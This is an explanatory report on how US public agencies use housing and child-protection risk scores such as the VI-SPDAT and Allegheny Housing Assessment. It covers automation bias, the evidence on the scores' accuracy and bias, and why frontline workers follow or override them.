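# Over-trust in public agencies' risk-assessment tools, and what it costs frontline workers to disagree

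## What are public risk-assessment tools, and what does it mean to trust one too much?

A risk-assessment tool is a questionnaire or statistical model that turns facts about a person or family into a score, either a number or a risk band, that is used in making an official decision. Public agencies that cannot house, investigate or check everyone use these tools to rank homeless people for subsidised housing, choose which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, and select benefit claims for closer review. The frontline workers who handle these cases are caseworkers, assessors, call screeners and outreach workers, some employed by government and others by charities under contract. Over-trust, whether by an agency or a worker, means relying on a tool more than its tested accuracy and purpose justify.

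In 2018 Roberto Rios, a case manager in Portland, Oregon, interviewed a homeless man of nearly 70 using the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that many US cities used to rank people for housing. The man had been homeless for at least 16 years and had once been a patient in the state psychiatric hospital, according to Street Roots (2018), a local newspaper. He had trouble remembering dates and events, and unanswered questions earned no points. His score was too low even for temporary help. Rios appealed, and a panel of seven added points based on what Rios told them, which nearly doubled the score, to 15. The man then qualified for two years of temporary housing assistance without support services, but not for permanent supportive housing, where the people at the top of the list had scores of 18 to 20.

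An official at the district attorney's office, who greeted the man most mornings, feared that he would fall asleep in a snowstorm and not wake up. Denis Theriault, who spoke for the local homelessness office, agreed that some deserving people might never get housing because there was too little of it. He said a lower score just meant that others were even more vulnerable. That is true only if the score measures vulnerability well, and this man's score had almost doubled while his condition stayed the same.

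### From facts to a score, and from a score to a decision

The VI-SPDAT adds up points for a person's own answers about health, arrests, drug use and daily life. Other tools, such as the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) in the county around Pittsburgh, draw on government records instead. Both tools are used in coordinated entry, the shared process by which a US locality assesses homeless people and ranks them for housing help.

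*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes one records-based model under a pseudonym. A worker asks a few questions to confirm that the applicant is eligible, then presses a button. The software pulls the person's records from the county's data warehouse and estimates the likelihood of three outcomes if the person stays homeless for another year: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking. It produces a score from 1 to 10, and the worker puts the applicant on the waiting lists that match it. The county uses these events, which appear in official records, as a measurable proxy for the harm that homelessness does to a person.

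A score affects people only when a rule connects it to a decision. In Los Angeles, that rule is a ranking. When a flat becomes vacant, the staff who match people to vacancies start with those who scored 17, the maximum, and work down through the 16s and 15s until they find someone who meets the building's conditions, as they explained in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023). A person with a low score never reaches the top of the list, so no one has to refuse them.

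In San Francisco in 2022, an adult needed 118 points to qualify for permanent supportive housing, and about a third of the people assessed reached that score. ProPublica's *San Francisco Rations Housing by Scoring Homeless People's Trauma* describes an 86-year-old woman who did not, though she had been homeless for 14 years. The city tied the threshold to the supply of housing. When family units ran short that February, it raised the family threshold from 40 points to 80, although families' needs had not lessened. The manager in charge expected the share of families who qualified to drop from 75 per cent to between 50 and 60. A cut-off of this sort reflects how much housing a city has as well as how badly people need it, and a worker who tells a client "you did not qualify" does not separate the two.

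In a third arrangement, the score sets a default decision, and departing from it takes an extra step. Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which scores reports from 1 to 20. The default for the highest-risk reports is to screen them in, meaning to send them for investigation, and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). An override is a decision that differs from the one the score or its attached rule recommends.

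### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output while missing or discounting evidence that it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a screener sends investigators to a family because of a high score, even though the caller's account and the file both point to a misunderstanding. An omission error is failing to act because the tool raised no flag. Rios would have made an omission error if he had looked at the old man in front of him, noted the low score and moved on to his next appointment.

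Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the term "automation bias" only when contrary evidence is within reach. A pilot who follows a bad instruction while the instruments visibly contradict it may show automation bias, but a pilot who follows the same instruction with nothing to contradict it does not. The paper also separates a weak form from a strong form. In the weak form, which resembles negligence, people never look at the available evidence. In the strong form, they look at it but defer to the machine anyway, treating it as the higher authority.

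Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is ignoring a tool's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, typically after seeing the tool make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found the two tendencies in different kinds of work. Studies of automation bias come largely from cockpits, medical diagnosis and control rooms, where a careful person could check whether the tool is right. Studies of algorithm aversion come largely from forecasting, where the outcome is not yet known and both people and machines will sometimes be wrong. Housing and child-protection scores are forecasts about people, which is a reason for caution in applying the cockpit findings, including the most famous one, to a welfare office.

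Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published their experiment in 1999. Skitka describes its design in *Automation*, her report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was very good but could fail. Across 100 events, the aid missed six prompts it should have given and gave a wrong prompt six other times.

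| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed, of six | 3.92 | no prompts to follow |
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unprompted events, compared with 3 per cent for those without it, and followed 65 per cent of the wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts, and only one student followed none. The group with the aid still scored about five points higher across the full set of events, so a tool can improve results overall while causing mistakes that people would not make without it.

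The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81 per cent on average when it was 94. Those who believed that following the aid made their own responses more accurate tended to make more errors, as did those who felt they could hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributed the result partly to the wish to save mental effort and partly to people's tendency to make less effort when they share a job, here with a computer. People also often treat computers as authorities, according to the article.

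These were undergraduates earning course credit, and they knew their gauges were infallible. Caseworkers have no such gauge. But professional pilots did something similar. In simulated flights described in the same Aviation Today article, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had other indicators to consult. Afterwards the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. What people say about their trust in a machine is therefore poor evidence of what they will do, which is a problem for any study of frontline workers that relies on interviews. Experience also gives little protection against the related problem of complacency, in which people busy with other tasks monitor an automated system too loosely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found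 complacency in novices and experts alike and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

The most prominent recent summary is the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of AI risks that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias much as Skitka did and judge that it persists with newer AI tools, though its size and duration appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable attitude towards AI or if correcting it took extra effort. The report covers general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, and its evidence does not come from public scoring tools, so it cannot establish how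 often housing assessors or call screeners go wrong. The effort finding still matters for them, because it means that a wrong output can go uncorrected even when nobody has much faith in it.

### Three situations that look alike from outside

Suppose an agency's files show that workers' decisions matched the score in nine cases out of ten. At least three things could explain that figure.

The agency may have built its process around the score, so that the paperwork includes no option for departing from it. For example, the VI-SPDAT's makers meant it to help identify the type of housing assistance that would suit a person, and later complained that cities were misusing it, as Coda Story reported. In such cases the agency relies on the score largely regardless of what individual workers think of it.

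Or the worker may believe the score. For example, a call screener might read a low score, conclude that the children are safe, and give less weight to what the caller has just said. This is the only one of the three situations that the laboratory work on automation bias describes directly.

A worker may also doubt a score but follow it because of the cost of disagreeing, which is the time, paperwork, scrutiny and personal advocacy that fall on a worker who does not follow a score. A county worker told Kuo and colleagues that the only way to fix a housing score she thought was wrong was to run the alternative questionnaire, adding that "we're really not supposed to do that". Written rules can also create this cost. Napa's VI-SPDAT score revision policy requires third-party documents before staff may change a score, such as a database record or a letter from an outreach or case worker other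 than the one asking for the change. Non-use is the wider term for declining to follow a score, whether by overriding it, using another assessment or seeking an exception.

A worker who doubts a score but complies with it can easily be mistaken for a case of strong automation bias, since in both cases the worker has seen contrary evidence and followed the tool. The difference is whether she believes the score or only acts on it. Jovchevski and colleagues draw a similar line when they say that errors due to an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. In the nine cases out of ten, the worker may also have assessed the family herself and reached a conclusion that matched the score. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what the worker would have decided without the score, what she thought of it, and what consequences an override would have had for her.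 The agency's response should depend on which explanation is right, because training people to be more sceptical of scores does not help a worker who is already sceptical but does not have the afternoon that an exception would take.

In Portland, two of the situations occurred together. The housing system relied on the score, but Rios did not believe it and could appeal through a procedure the city had adopted that year. Only four cases had gone before the appeal panel when Street Roots wrote about it.

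### What would make trust excessive

Saying that someone trusts a tool "too much" means comparing how much they rely on it with how much they should. This was easy in the simulator because the gauges always showed the correct answer. For a public agency, the comparison has three parts, and people who argue about over-trust often have different parts in mind.

How much reliance on a tool is justified depends partly on its measured accuracy. Accuracy is measured over many cases, so a single right or wrong score does not prove whether relying on the tool was a mistake. An agency that has never tested its tool on its own population does not know how much reliance would be justified. The agency is mainly responsible here, because workers seldom have the figures. The developers of the housing model that Kuo and colleagues studied would not tell even the county's field staff how it weighed its inputs.

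A tool can also be trusted for the wrong purpose. One that predicts emergency-room visits well may still be a poor guide to who will freeze. In 2016 Community Solutions, one of the two groups behind the VI-SPDAT, warned of the "Robot Trap", the false idea that the questionnaire could "eliminate the need for human judgment in housing decisions". De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related point about child protection, where a screener may consider the score a sound estimate of long-term risk and still depart from it, because recent investigations and the content of the call also bear on whether to send someone out. They therefore distinguish trust in a tool from adherence to it.

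The last part is what the worker knows that the tool does not contain. Hazel Lopez, who directs coordinated entry at a Los Angeles charity, told The Markup about a terminally ill cancer patient who had not been homeless for long and so might not have scored high. An official who had only a list could reasonably have followed the score, but someone who had met the patient could not. The charity's staff went directly to the housing authority and argued for an exception. A worker's private knowledge does not always improve on a score, however. Workers can favour some clients or judge poorly on a bad day, and their hunches are evidence only to the extent that similar hunches have turned out right.

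Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, gave the classic account of this room for judgement in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers face more demand than they can meet and rules that never quite fit the individual client, and that the routines they devise to cope become, in effect, the policy that the public experiences. Workers keep this street-level discretion even when agencies introduce scoring. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), an ethnographic study, found that frontline workers in Toronto's homelessness system used rules of thumb alongside the city's standardised data procedures to deal with uncertainty, scarce resources and clients who did not want to share information. In Los Angeles, some case managers use their discretion when completing the questionnaire that produces the score. Evelin Montoya,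 who matches people to vacancies there, told The Markup of case managers "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17", because they know that a high score leads to housing. These case managers don't need to override scores, so a count of overrides would miss their use of discretion.

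## How do the housing tools produce a score, and how well do the scores measure need?

The Los Angeles case managers whose clients all score 17 work in a coordinated entry system, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required since 2012 as a condition of its homelessness funding. Each of the roughly 400 local planning bodies must assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first in line for housing, according to *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021). Before this requirement, most places took people in order of arrival or held a lottery, according to *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* (Stern, 2024).

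HUD lets each locality choose its tool, but the VI-SPDAT was the only one it named. HUD described the questionnaire as evidence-informed rather than evidence-based. Its makers had drawn on published research and field trials, but the tool had not undergone rigorous statistical testing.

A high score mostly leads to either permanent supportive housing, which is a subsidised home with support services and no time limit, or rapid rehousing, which is temporary help with rent and with finding a place. Both are scarce. In 2019, about 800 long-term places came free in Allegheny County for more than 2,000 eligible households that had been assessed, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

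### Adding up a VI-SPDAT score

The consulting firm OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions designed the VI-SPDAT as a quick first screen for places too busy to assess everyone in depth. A staff member or volunteer reads out the questions, in person or by phone, and needs no special training. The form for single adults, OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), gives the usual length as under seven minutes, but in Allegheny County the interview could take 45 minutes.

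Of the 17 points, one is for being 60 or older, two are for housing history, four for risks, four for daily life and six for health. Each point is all or nothing, and several questions often count toward the same point. Someone who has had four contacts in six months with emergency rooms, ambulances, hospitals, crisis lines, police or jail gets one point, as does someone who has had forty. Six questions on physical health also share a single point, so someone with heart disease and a serious disability scores no higher on that item than someone who puts off seeing a doctor.

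Suppose a woman of 62 has slept in her car for two years. She gets one point each for her age, sleeping outside the shelter system, the length of her homelessness, heart disease, having no income and having no activities that make her happy, for a total of 6. If she also admits that she once lost a flat because of drinking, she gains a point for substance use. If she says that she has lost housing because of her mental health too, she gains another. These two painful answers raise her score to 9, because the form adds an extra point for having points in physical health, substance use and mental health together.

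A VI-SPDAT score of 0 to 3 suggests no housing help, 4 to 7 suggests an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more suggests an assessment for permanent supportive housing. The makers expected this assessment to be a longer evaluation, in which a trained worker would check the answers against other evidence. According to the form, the VI-SPDAT "does not make decisions; it informs decisions".

A person's score can depend heavily on what they are willing to disclose. Stern reports that in late 2021 Debra Gatlin, who helps to house clients of the Los Angeles County mental health department, met a man who had taken the survey at least twice and had a score of 6. Gatlin told him that the questions were meant to help him and would not get him into trouble. He then described parts of his history he had previously withheld, and scored 16.

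### Does the VI-SPDAT measure vulnerability?

A client's score can change because his life has changed, so one large change is weak evidence that the tool is unreliable. Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, examined the records of 1,495 single adults in one Midwestern locality, some of whom had taken the questionnaire more than once. They found poor test-retest reliability, meaning that the same person often got a different result on another occasion, and poor agreement between interviewers. They suggested several causes, including inadequate training, clients' wish to give respectable answers, and workers who misreported answers to help clients get housing. People with higher scores tended to return to homeless services within two years more often, but the link was not statistically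 significant.

In a larger study with results more favourable to the tool, Petry and colleagues followed 11,036 adults in 16 localities who had left homelessness after living on the streets or in vehicles. Within a year, 33 per cent of those who had scored 8 or more were back in the homeless-services system, compared with 15 per cent of those who had scored 4 to 7. Each additional point was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of returning, after adjustment for age, race, gender, sexual orientation and year of assessment. Among people who scored exactly 8, about 16 per cent returned after moving into permanent supportive housing and 49 per cent after rapid rehousing. This is consistent with the 8-point threshold identifying people who need more than short-term help.

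Localities did not assign the two kinds of housing at random, however, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The sample also left out 4,096 people who were still waiting and 868 who had died. The study can show that high scorers found it harder to stay housed, but not that the score identified the people who would come to most harm while they waited. The researchers say their work is not a formal test of validity. They also describe a North Carolina study in which Thomas and colleagues (2019) gave 197 chronically homeless adults established measures of trauma, physical and mental health, and substance abuse. VI-SPDAT answers correlated only weakly with those measures. Together, these studies support using the score as a rough first sort, but they give little reason to think that a person with 11 points needs a home more than a person with 10.

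The errors may also fall unevenly by race. Petry and colleagues report that Wilkey and colleagues (2019) studied four localities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington and found that people of colour were 32 per cent less likely than white people to receive a high score. This gap does not by itself prove bias, since the groups might differ in need. Courtney Cronley (2022), a social-work researcher, examined bias more directly by testing whether saying that trauma or abuse had caused one's homelessness predicted the total score, and whether that relationship differed by race and gender, a design outlined for Homeless Hub (2021). Black and white women had similarly raised odds of reporting trauma as the cause, but white women scored consistently higher than Black women and men of either race.

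A three-year project in Los Angeles, led from the University of Southern California, compared scores with county data on people's later psychiatric holds, emergency-room visits, jail stays, continued homelessness and deaths. Black clients were 6 per cent more likely than white clients to have scores that understated their vulnerability by this measure, and Latino clients 3 per cent more likely, according to Stern. Frontline staff had noticed a similar gap, though few rated the questionnaire highly even for white clients. In a survey of 45 service providers in the project's report, CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), only 13 per cent thought the tool worked very well for white clients, and 6 per cent thought so for Black clients.

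The researchers then cut the questionnaire from 35 questions to 19, keeping mainly those that helped predict jail, hospitalisation, psychiatric holds or death. An advisory board that included people who had been homeless reworded most of the questions. Eighteen case managers tried the new version with 49 clients, and both groups responded well to the wording. A pilot of that size doesn't establish whether the new scores are more accurate in daily use. CESTTRR also cautions that some people with low scores may need permanent supportive housing, while some with high scores may manage with less.

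In December 2024, Stern still described the new approach as a pilot and gave 8 as the county's threshold score for priority. It is unclear whether Los Angeles has since replaced the old questionnaire.

### From county records to a score of 1 to 10

Allegheny County stopped using the VI-SPDAT in August 2020. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues report in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) that the county's own 2018 analysis had found the questionnaire ineffective at identifying the people at greatest risk. Staff also disliked asking people in a crisis about sex, drugs and self-harm. Researchers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland built the replacement, AHA, and described their method in *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020).

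The developers started with 5,531 past assessments and extracted more than 370 facts for each from what county records held about the person on that date, such as months spent in jail, days of psychiatric treatment and earlier shelter stays. They then checked the following 12 months for three events: a jail booking, a psychiatric inpatient stay paid for by Medicaid, and repeated emergency-room visits. A statistical method called LASSO regression kept the facts that helped to predict each event and discarded the rest. This produced three models, each of which scores an applicant from 1 to 20.

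A single scale needs some way to combine them. The developers converted each model's score into points:

| Model score | Points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 |
| 18–19 | 4 |
| 15–17 | 3 |
| 10–14 | 2 |
| 5–9 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 0 |

A man who scores 12 for jail, 18 for emergency-room use and 7 for psychiatric inpatient care gets 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 points out of a possible 15. His final score depends on how that total compares with other people's, because the developers sorted the totals into ten equal-sized groups numbered from 1 to 10. A score of 10 means that someone is in the riskiest tenth, but it does not correspond to any fixed level of danger.

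This arithmetic favours people with several moderate risks over people with one extreme risk. Someone with the top score of 20 on the jail model and less than 5 on the other two gets 5 points, while someone with 10 on all three gets 6 and ranks higher.

In August 2025, the county added a fourth model, which predicts whether a person will use a shelter or have contact with street outreach in the next 12 months, and gave it half of the total weight. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a top score on this model adds 15 points, while a top score on any of the other three adds 5. If the man in the example scored 16 for future homelessness, he would gain 9 points, for a total of 16 out of 30. If he scored 3, he would gain nothing and stay at 7.

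The county also retrained the models on assessments made between 2016 and mid-2024. It used 18,008 assessments to predict jail and homelessness. To predict psychiatric stays and emergency-room visits, it used only the 13,673 assessments of people enrolled in Medicaid, because it could not observe those events for anyone else. It left out people who had received housing, so that the scores would estimate what happens to someone who doesn't get it. Single people who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get housing, so scores near the top of the scale matter most. The county's public guide says that race is not an input, but the new method report lists race among the features the analysts considered.

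### When a questionnaire supplements the records

AHA has little data on applicants who are new to the county. For these cases, the developers built Alt-AHA from the old VI-SPDAT answers. They first removed 39 questions that staff had always been uncomfortable asking or that repeated others, then kept the remaining questions that best predicted the same three events.

Cheng and colleagues list four situations in which workers must use Alt-AHA. One is a low "data quality indicator", a flag that appears when the person's identification number in the county database is less than 90 days old. The others are a move to the county within the past 90 days, a history of living there on and off, and flight from domestic violence that may have kept the person away from services. Workers sometimes use Alt-AHA in other cases too, and they must always record a reason for using it. AHA still produces a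 score, and the higher of the two scores is used, so the Alt-AHA questionnaire can't lower an applicant's place on the list.

### How accurate are the Allegheny scores?

The county reports accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later had the predicted event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip would achieve 50 per cent, and a perfect tool 100.

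| Event in the next 12 months | VI-SPDAT | AHA before the 2025 update | AHA since the update | Alt-AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatient stay | 59% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 73% | 72% | 70% |
| Four or more emergency-room visits | 57% | 68% | 66% | 74% |
| Shelter use or outreach contact | 52% | 54% | 68% | 55% |

AHA ranks people better than the VI-SPDAT did on all four events. The VI-SPDAT still did badly when the developers left out everyone who had received housing. They checked this because people with high VI-SPDAT scores got housing, which may have protected them from jail and hospital and made the old tool look worse than it was.

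Before the update, though, AHA was barely better than chance at predicting further homelessness, the outcome that housing most directly prevents. Its AUCs were also higher at launch. The 2020 report gave 83 per cent for psychiatric stays, 71 for jail and 79 for emergency-room use, based on 1,726 assessments that the developers had held back for testing. The later figures come from different years and a differently chosen group of applicants, so the drop does not prove that the model became less accurate, but it does make the launch figures a poor guide to its accuracy now.

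The first three figures in the Alt-AHA column date from 2020 and overstate how well the questionnaire performs, because they rest partly on the same assessments that the developers used to build it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls Alt-AHA slightly less accurate than AHA, but the AHA range it cites, 74 to 84 per cent, is well above the 66 to 72 per cent in its own current table. Nobody has published a fair comparison of the two on recent applicants.

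A worker assessing one person learns more from the results at the top of the scale than from an average. Among people who score 10, 58 per cent use a shelter or have outreach contact within a year, compared with 32 per cent of all applicants. For jail the figures are 39 and 16 per cent, and for psychiatric stays 29 and 12. People who score 10 therefore have these outcomes at roughly twice the overall rate, but most do not go to jail, and most do not have a psychiatric stay. The top tenth also contains only about a quarter of those who will have a psychiatric stay and a sixth of those who will be homeless again, so a score of 6 or 7 does not mean that someone will be all right. Even a perfect model could not fit everyone who will be homeless again into the top tenth, because they make up nearly a third of applicants.

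### The proxy problem

All these accuracy figures are based on contact with public services as a proxy for harm, so someone who avoids hospitals can look safe.

A man who has slept under a bridge for ten years, distrusts doctors and has never been arrested would have little in his file to raise the score the models give him. If his health failed over the next year and he still stayed away from hospital, the accuracy test would count his low score as a correct prediction. The mistake would not show up in the AUC, because the missing visits would both keep his score low and make his outcome look good.

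The data quality indicator, meant as a safeguard for people with few records, may also miss him. It depends on the age of his identification number, so a single contact with the county years ago would be enough to satisfy it. The VI-SPDAT at least included a question about whether people avoided getting help when they were sick, and a yes added a point. Alt-AHA includes a version of that question, but AHA has no equivalent because there are no records of visits people avoided.

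The developers raised this problem themselves in the Centre for Social Data Analytics report. People without transport may be less able to reach an emergency room, they note, so those who get there could be in less danger than those who don't. They dropped a fourth model, which predicted use of addiction services, partly because treatment can be a good sign. Eticas, a firm the county hired to audit the tool, also warned that some high-risk groups might rarely use hospitals or go to jail. It found only small discrepancies by race and judged that the model slightly under-protected women.

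The 2025 update removes part of this problem but introduces another. In 2020 the developers tried to predict long-term homelessness but gave up. The people those models ranked highest were no more likely to die than anyone else, which suggested that repeated shelter use was a poor sign of who was worst off. The county now reasons that housing is most useful to people who would otherwise stay homeless. But its measure of homelessness counts only shelter stays and outreach contacts, so it misses a woman who sleeps on an acquaintance's sofa to stay off the street. The analysts expected the update to reduce women's share of single applicants with a score of 10 from 30 per cent to 23 per cent, which they attributed to men's higher rate of recorded homelessness.

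The developers defend their proxies mainly by checking scores against deaths, which appear in official records whether or not the person ever saw a doctor. People scoring in the top tenth were 2.09 times as likely as everyone else to die within a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.57 to 2.60). This is good evidence that high scores identify people in real danger, but weaker evidence about low scores, because at that ratio about four in five deaths would still occur outside the top tenth. The check does not show how many of those people had stayed away from services.

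AHA's developers also argue that self-reports miss things that records catch. Many people whose records showed time in jail had said on the VI-SPDAT that they had never been there, and early evidence suggested that such gaps were not random. The developers then simulated how each tool would allocate 415 places for single people. The two tools agreed on 176 of them. AHA gave 76 more places to Black applicants than the VI-SPDAT did, and 56 fewer to people who were chronically homeless. The developers also compared average AHA scores, which were 4.57 for applicants who would get a place only under the VI-SPDAT and 9.19 for those who would get one only under AHA. This comparison is circular because it judges the VI-SPDAT by AHA's own scores.

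The benefit to applicants is easier to accept, because AHA spares most of them a long interview. Under the old system, a person in a housing crisis might spend 45 minutes answering questions about self-harm and selling sex, and still be offered nothing. People who had been through the interview confirmed in focus groups that the questions were hard to answer, and much of the information was already in the county's files. Applicants with too few records still have to answer similar questions. The Alt-AHA form for adults without children has 27, which cover drugs, mental illness, violence at home and jail.

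## Have agencies trusted scores beyond what the evidence supports?

Agencies have relied on housing scores more than the evidence supports. Many localities used the VI-SPDAT to decide who got housing, although its makers intended it as a first screen and it had not been rigorously tested. It is harder to establish whether the officials in charge believed the scores, because an agency with too few homes has reasons other than accuracy to want a ranking.

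### How a first screen became the decision

Iain De Jong, who heads OrgCode, told Coda Story that people "just skipped over" the fuller assessment that should have followed the VI-SPDAT interview. Some told his firm that they didn't have time, or that following up was hard work, unlike the survey. He called basing housing decisions on the tool's output one of its "gross misunderstandings and misuses".

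De Jong blames the localities, but he had a reputation to protect. The form made the misuse easy, because localities that left out the follow-up could use its score bands as a ready-made rule for allocating homes.

But Community Solutions had warned the localities in *These Are Not the Droids You Are Looking For* (2016), the blog post that named the "Robot Trap". The post told them to use the questionnaire but "not to surrender to it". It advised them to weigh the score alongside other facts, such as how long someone had been homeless and whether they were a veteran, and to change their policy when their own data showed that it was not working. Community Solutions wrote the post because people kept asking whether they should rank by VI-SPDAT score at all, so some of those using the score in 2016 already had doubts about it.

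In December 2020 OrgCode, which made the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, announced that it would begin phasing it out and would stop supporting cities that used the most common version. Authorities in at least 40 states had adopted some form of it, and many kept using it. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) lists Santa Clara County in California and parts of Canada among the places still using it in 2024. Los Angeles was also still using it that year.

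### San Francisco's cut-off

San Francisco wrote its own questionnaire, the Primary Assessment, with community input. It works much like the VI-SPDAT. People who score below the city's threshold go into "problem-solving", which offers help other than a permanent home.

Of 11,979 single adults assessed between July 2018 and June 2021, 69 per cent scored below the threshold, according to city data that Coda Story obtained through a records request. Families and young people did better, with 88 per cent of families and 58 per cent of young applicants getting a housing referral.

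The city would have turned most single adults away under any method, because the threshold follows the supply of housing, so the 69 per cent figure alone does not show over-trust. Over-trust depends on whether the score picked out the right 31 per cent and whether anyone could correct its mistakes.

Case managers and assessors could not change a score, even if they thought it was wrong. The city also did not tell assessors how it weighted the answers, because it did not want them to coach their clients. According to a breakdown that Coda Story reviewed, more than 15 years of homelessness added 15 points, and needing help with daily activities or with keeping a home added nine. Violence in a person's current living situation could add 12, but only for someone aged 24 or under, so a 25-year-old woman in the same danger got no points for it.

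Compass Family Services, a San Francisco charity, ran a housing programme for pregnant women and new mothers. One of its clients had just had a baby with special needs and had nowhere to live, but her score put her in the "problem-solving" category. Because the agency relied on that score, Compass could not give her a place in its own programme, even though its staff knew her and wanted to help. Its social workers eventually lost touch with her.

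The city rejected the criticism. Denny Machuca-Grebe, a spokesman for its homelessness department, wrote that human decision-making was "still very much a part of the process" and that the system tried to centre clients' choices. People who qualified for permanent supportive housing could receive up to three offers, and families with a temporary rent subsidy could ask for a case review when a supportive home became available. But these options were only for people already approved for help. Someone below the threshold could ask for a clinical review or take the assessment again six months later.

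The city has since reviewed the system but has not replaced the score. Focus Strategies, a research firm the city hired, reported in 2022 that local charity staff thought the process focused too much on an overall score and too little on finding the right help, according to the local news site The Frisc. City officials told the firm that the questionnaire was good at identifying those most in need. In January 2023 a working group of officials, homelessness workers and residents recommended abolishing the scoring and automatically putting everyone who came for help on the housing list.

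By about the end of 2025 the city had opened more access points and set common training standards, but it had not changed the questionnaire or its scoring. The department was waiting for a study by a contractor it had hired that March, with results due in early 2026. It is unclear whether that study has led to a new system.

Maria Zavala, who came to San Francisco from Honduras in 2023 with her husband and three children, spent two years on the list. Her seven-year-old daughter became seriously ill and had several operations in August 2025. Zavala told The Frisc that she submitted letters from the hospital, as Compass had advised, and that the family's score then went down. She said the questions were about her health and her husband's, never the children's. The family eventually got a home through a separate lottery for affordable flats, around the time the scoring system produced an offer.

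### Why an agency might rely on a score it doubts

An agency's use of scores doesn't show that its officials thought they were accurate. Some may have, but scarcity alone would push an agency to rank people. San Francisco assessed 7,406 people in the 2020 fiscal year and made 1,332 housing placements, according to Mary Kate Bacalao's *The Hunger Games of Homeless Services*. Bacalao, who worked for Compass and wants coordinated entry redesigned or abolished, argues that such systems start from the number of homes available and use the score to justify refusing everyone else, which would make the score's acceptance matter more to a city than its accuracy.

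Federal money is another reason a city has a standard assessment and an order of priority. HUD awards about $2.5 billion a year through the programme that requires coordinated entry. San Francisco's share was recently almost $60 million, or about a tenth of its homelessness department's budget, The Frisc reports. But the funding does not explain why a caseworker is not allowed to correct a score, since HUD let localities choose their own tools and one of the VI-SPDAT's makers was urging localities to consider other information.

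A number is also easier to defend than a judgement. Supporters of coordinated entry complained that under the old arrangements charities picked the easiest clients and some homeless people gamed the system. A fixed score protects an official from accusations of favouritism, but not always from pressure. One Los Angeles policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that when a politician calls about a particular client, "we have to do it", whatever the client's VI-SPDAT score. An official who takes such calls might well want a firm rule to cite, even if she thinks the score behind it is poor.

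A similar explanation can account for the secrecy about the weights. San Francisco hid them because it expected case managers to inflate their clients' answers. That is evidence of how much the city trusted its workers, but little evidence of how accurate it thought the questionnaire was.

An agency's response to evidence against its tool is a better indication of what it believes. Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT after its own analysis came out against the tool, as one would expect of an agency that cares about accuracy. If another agency got the same results but kept the tool because replacing it would be expensive, that would suggest it was using the tool for convenience. If an agency never runs such an analysis, both explanations remain possible.

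Researchers could also ask officials to estimate how often people with high scores come to harm, then show them the real figures and see whether they change the rules. If officials guess 80 per cent, learn that the true figure is 40, and then give caseworkers more room to depart from the score, their earlier reliance probably rested on a mistaken belief. If they correctly guess 40 and keep the strict cut-off anyway, they are using the score for some other reason. It would also help to study what happens when an agency gets more homes or staff. Reliance caused by lack of time should ease when caseworkers have time for a full assessment.

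The available evidence on San Francisco is mixed. Its officials said that the questionnaire identified need well, which is direct evidence that they trusted it, but they were defending a policy under review. They also raised and lowered the threshold to match the supply of homes, but a city would have to do that whether or not it trusted the score.

### What Los Angeles officials want from AI

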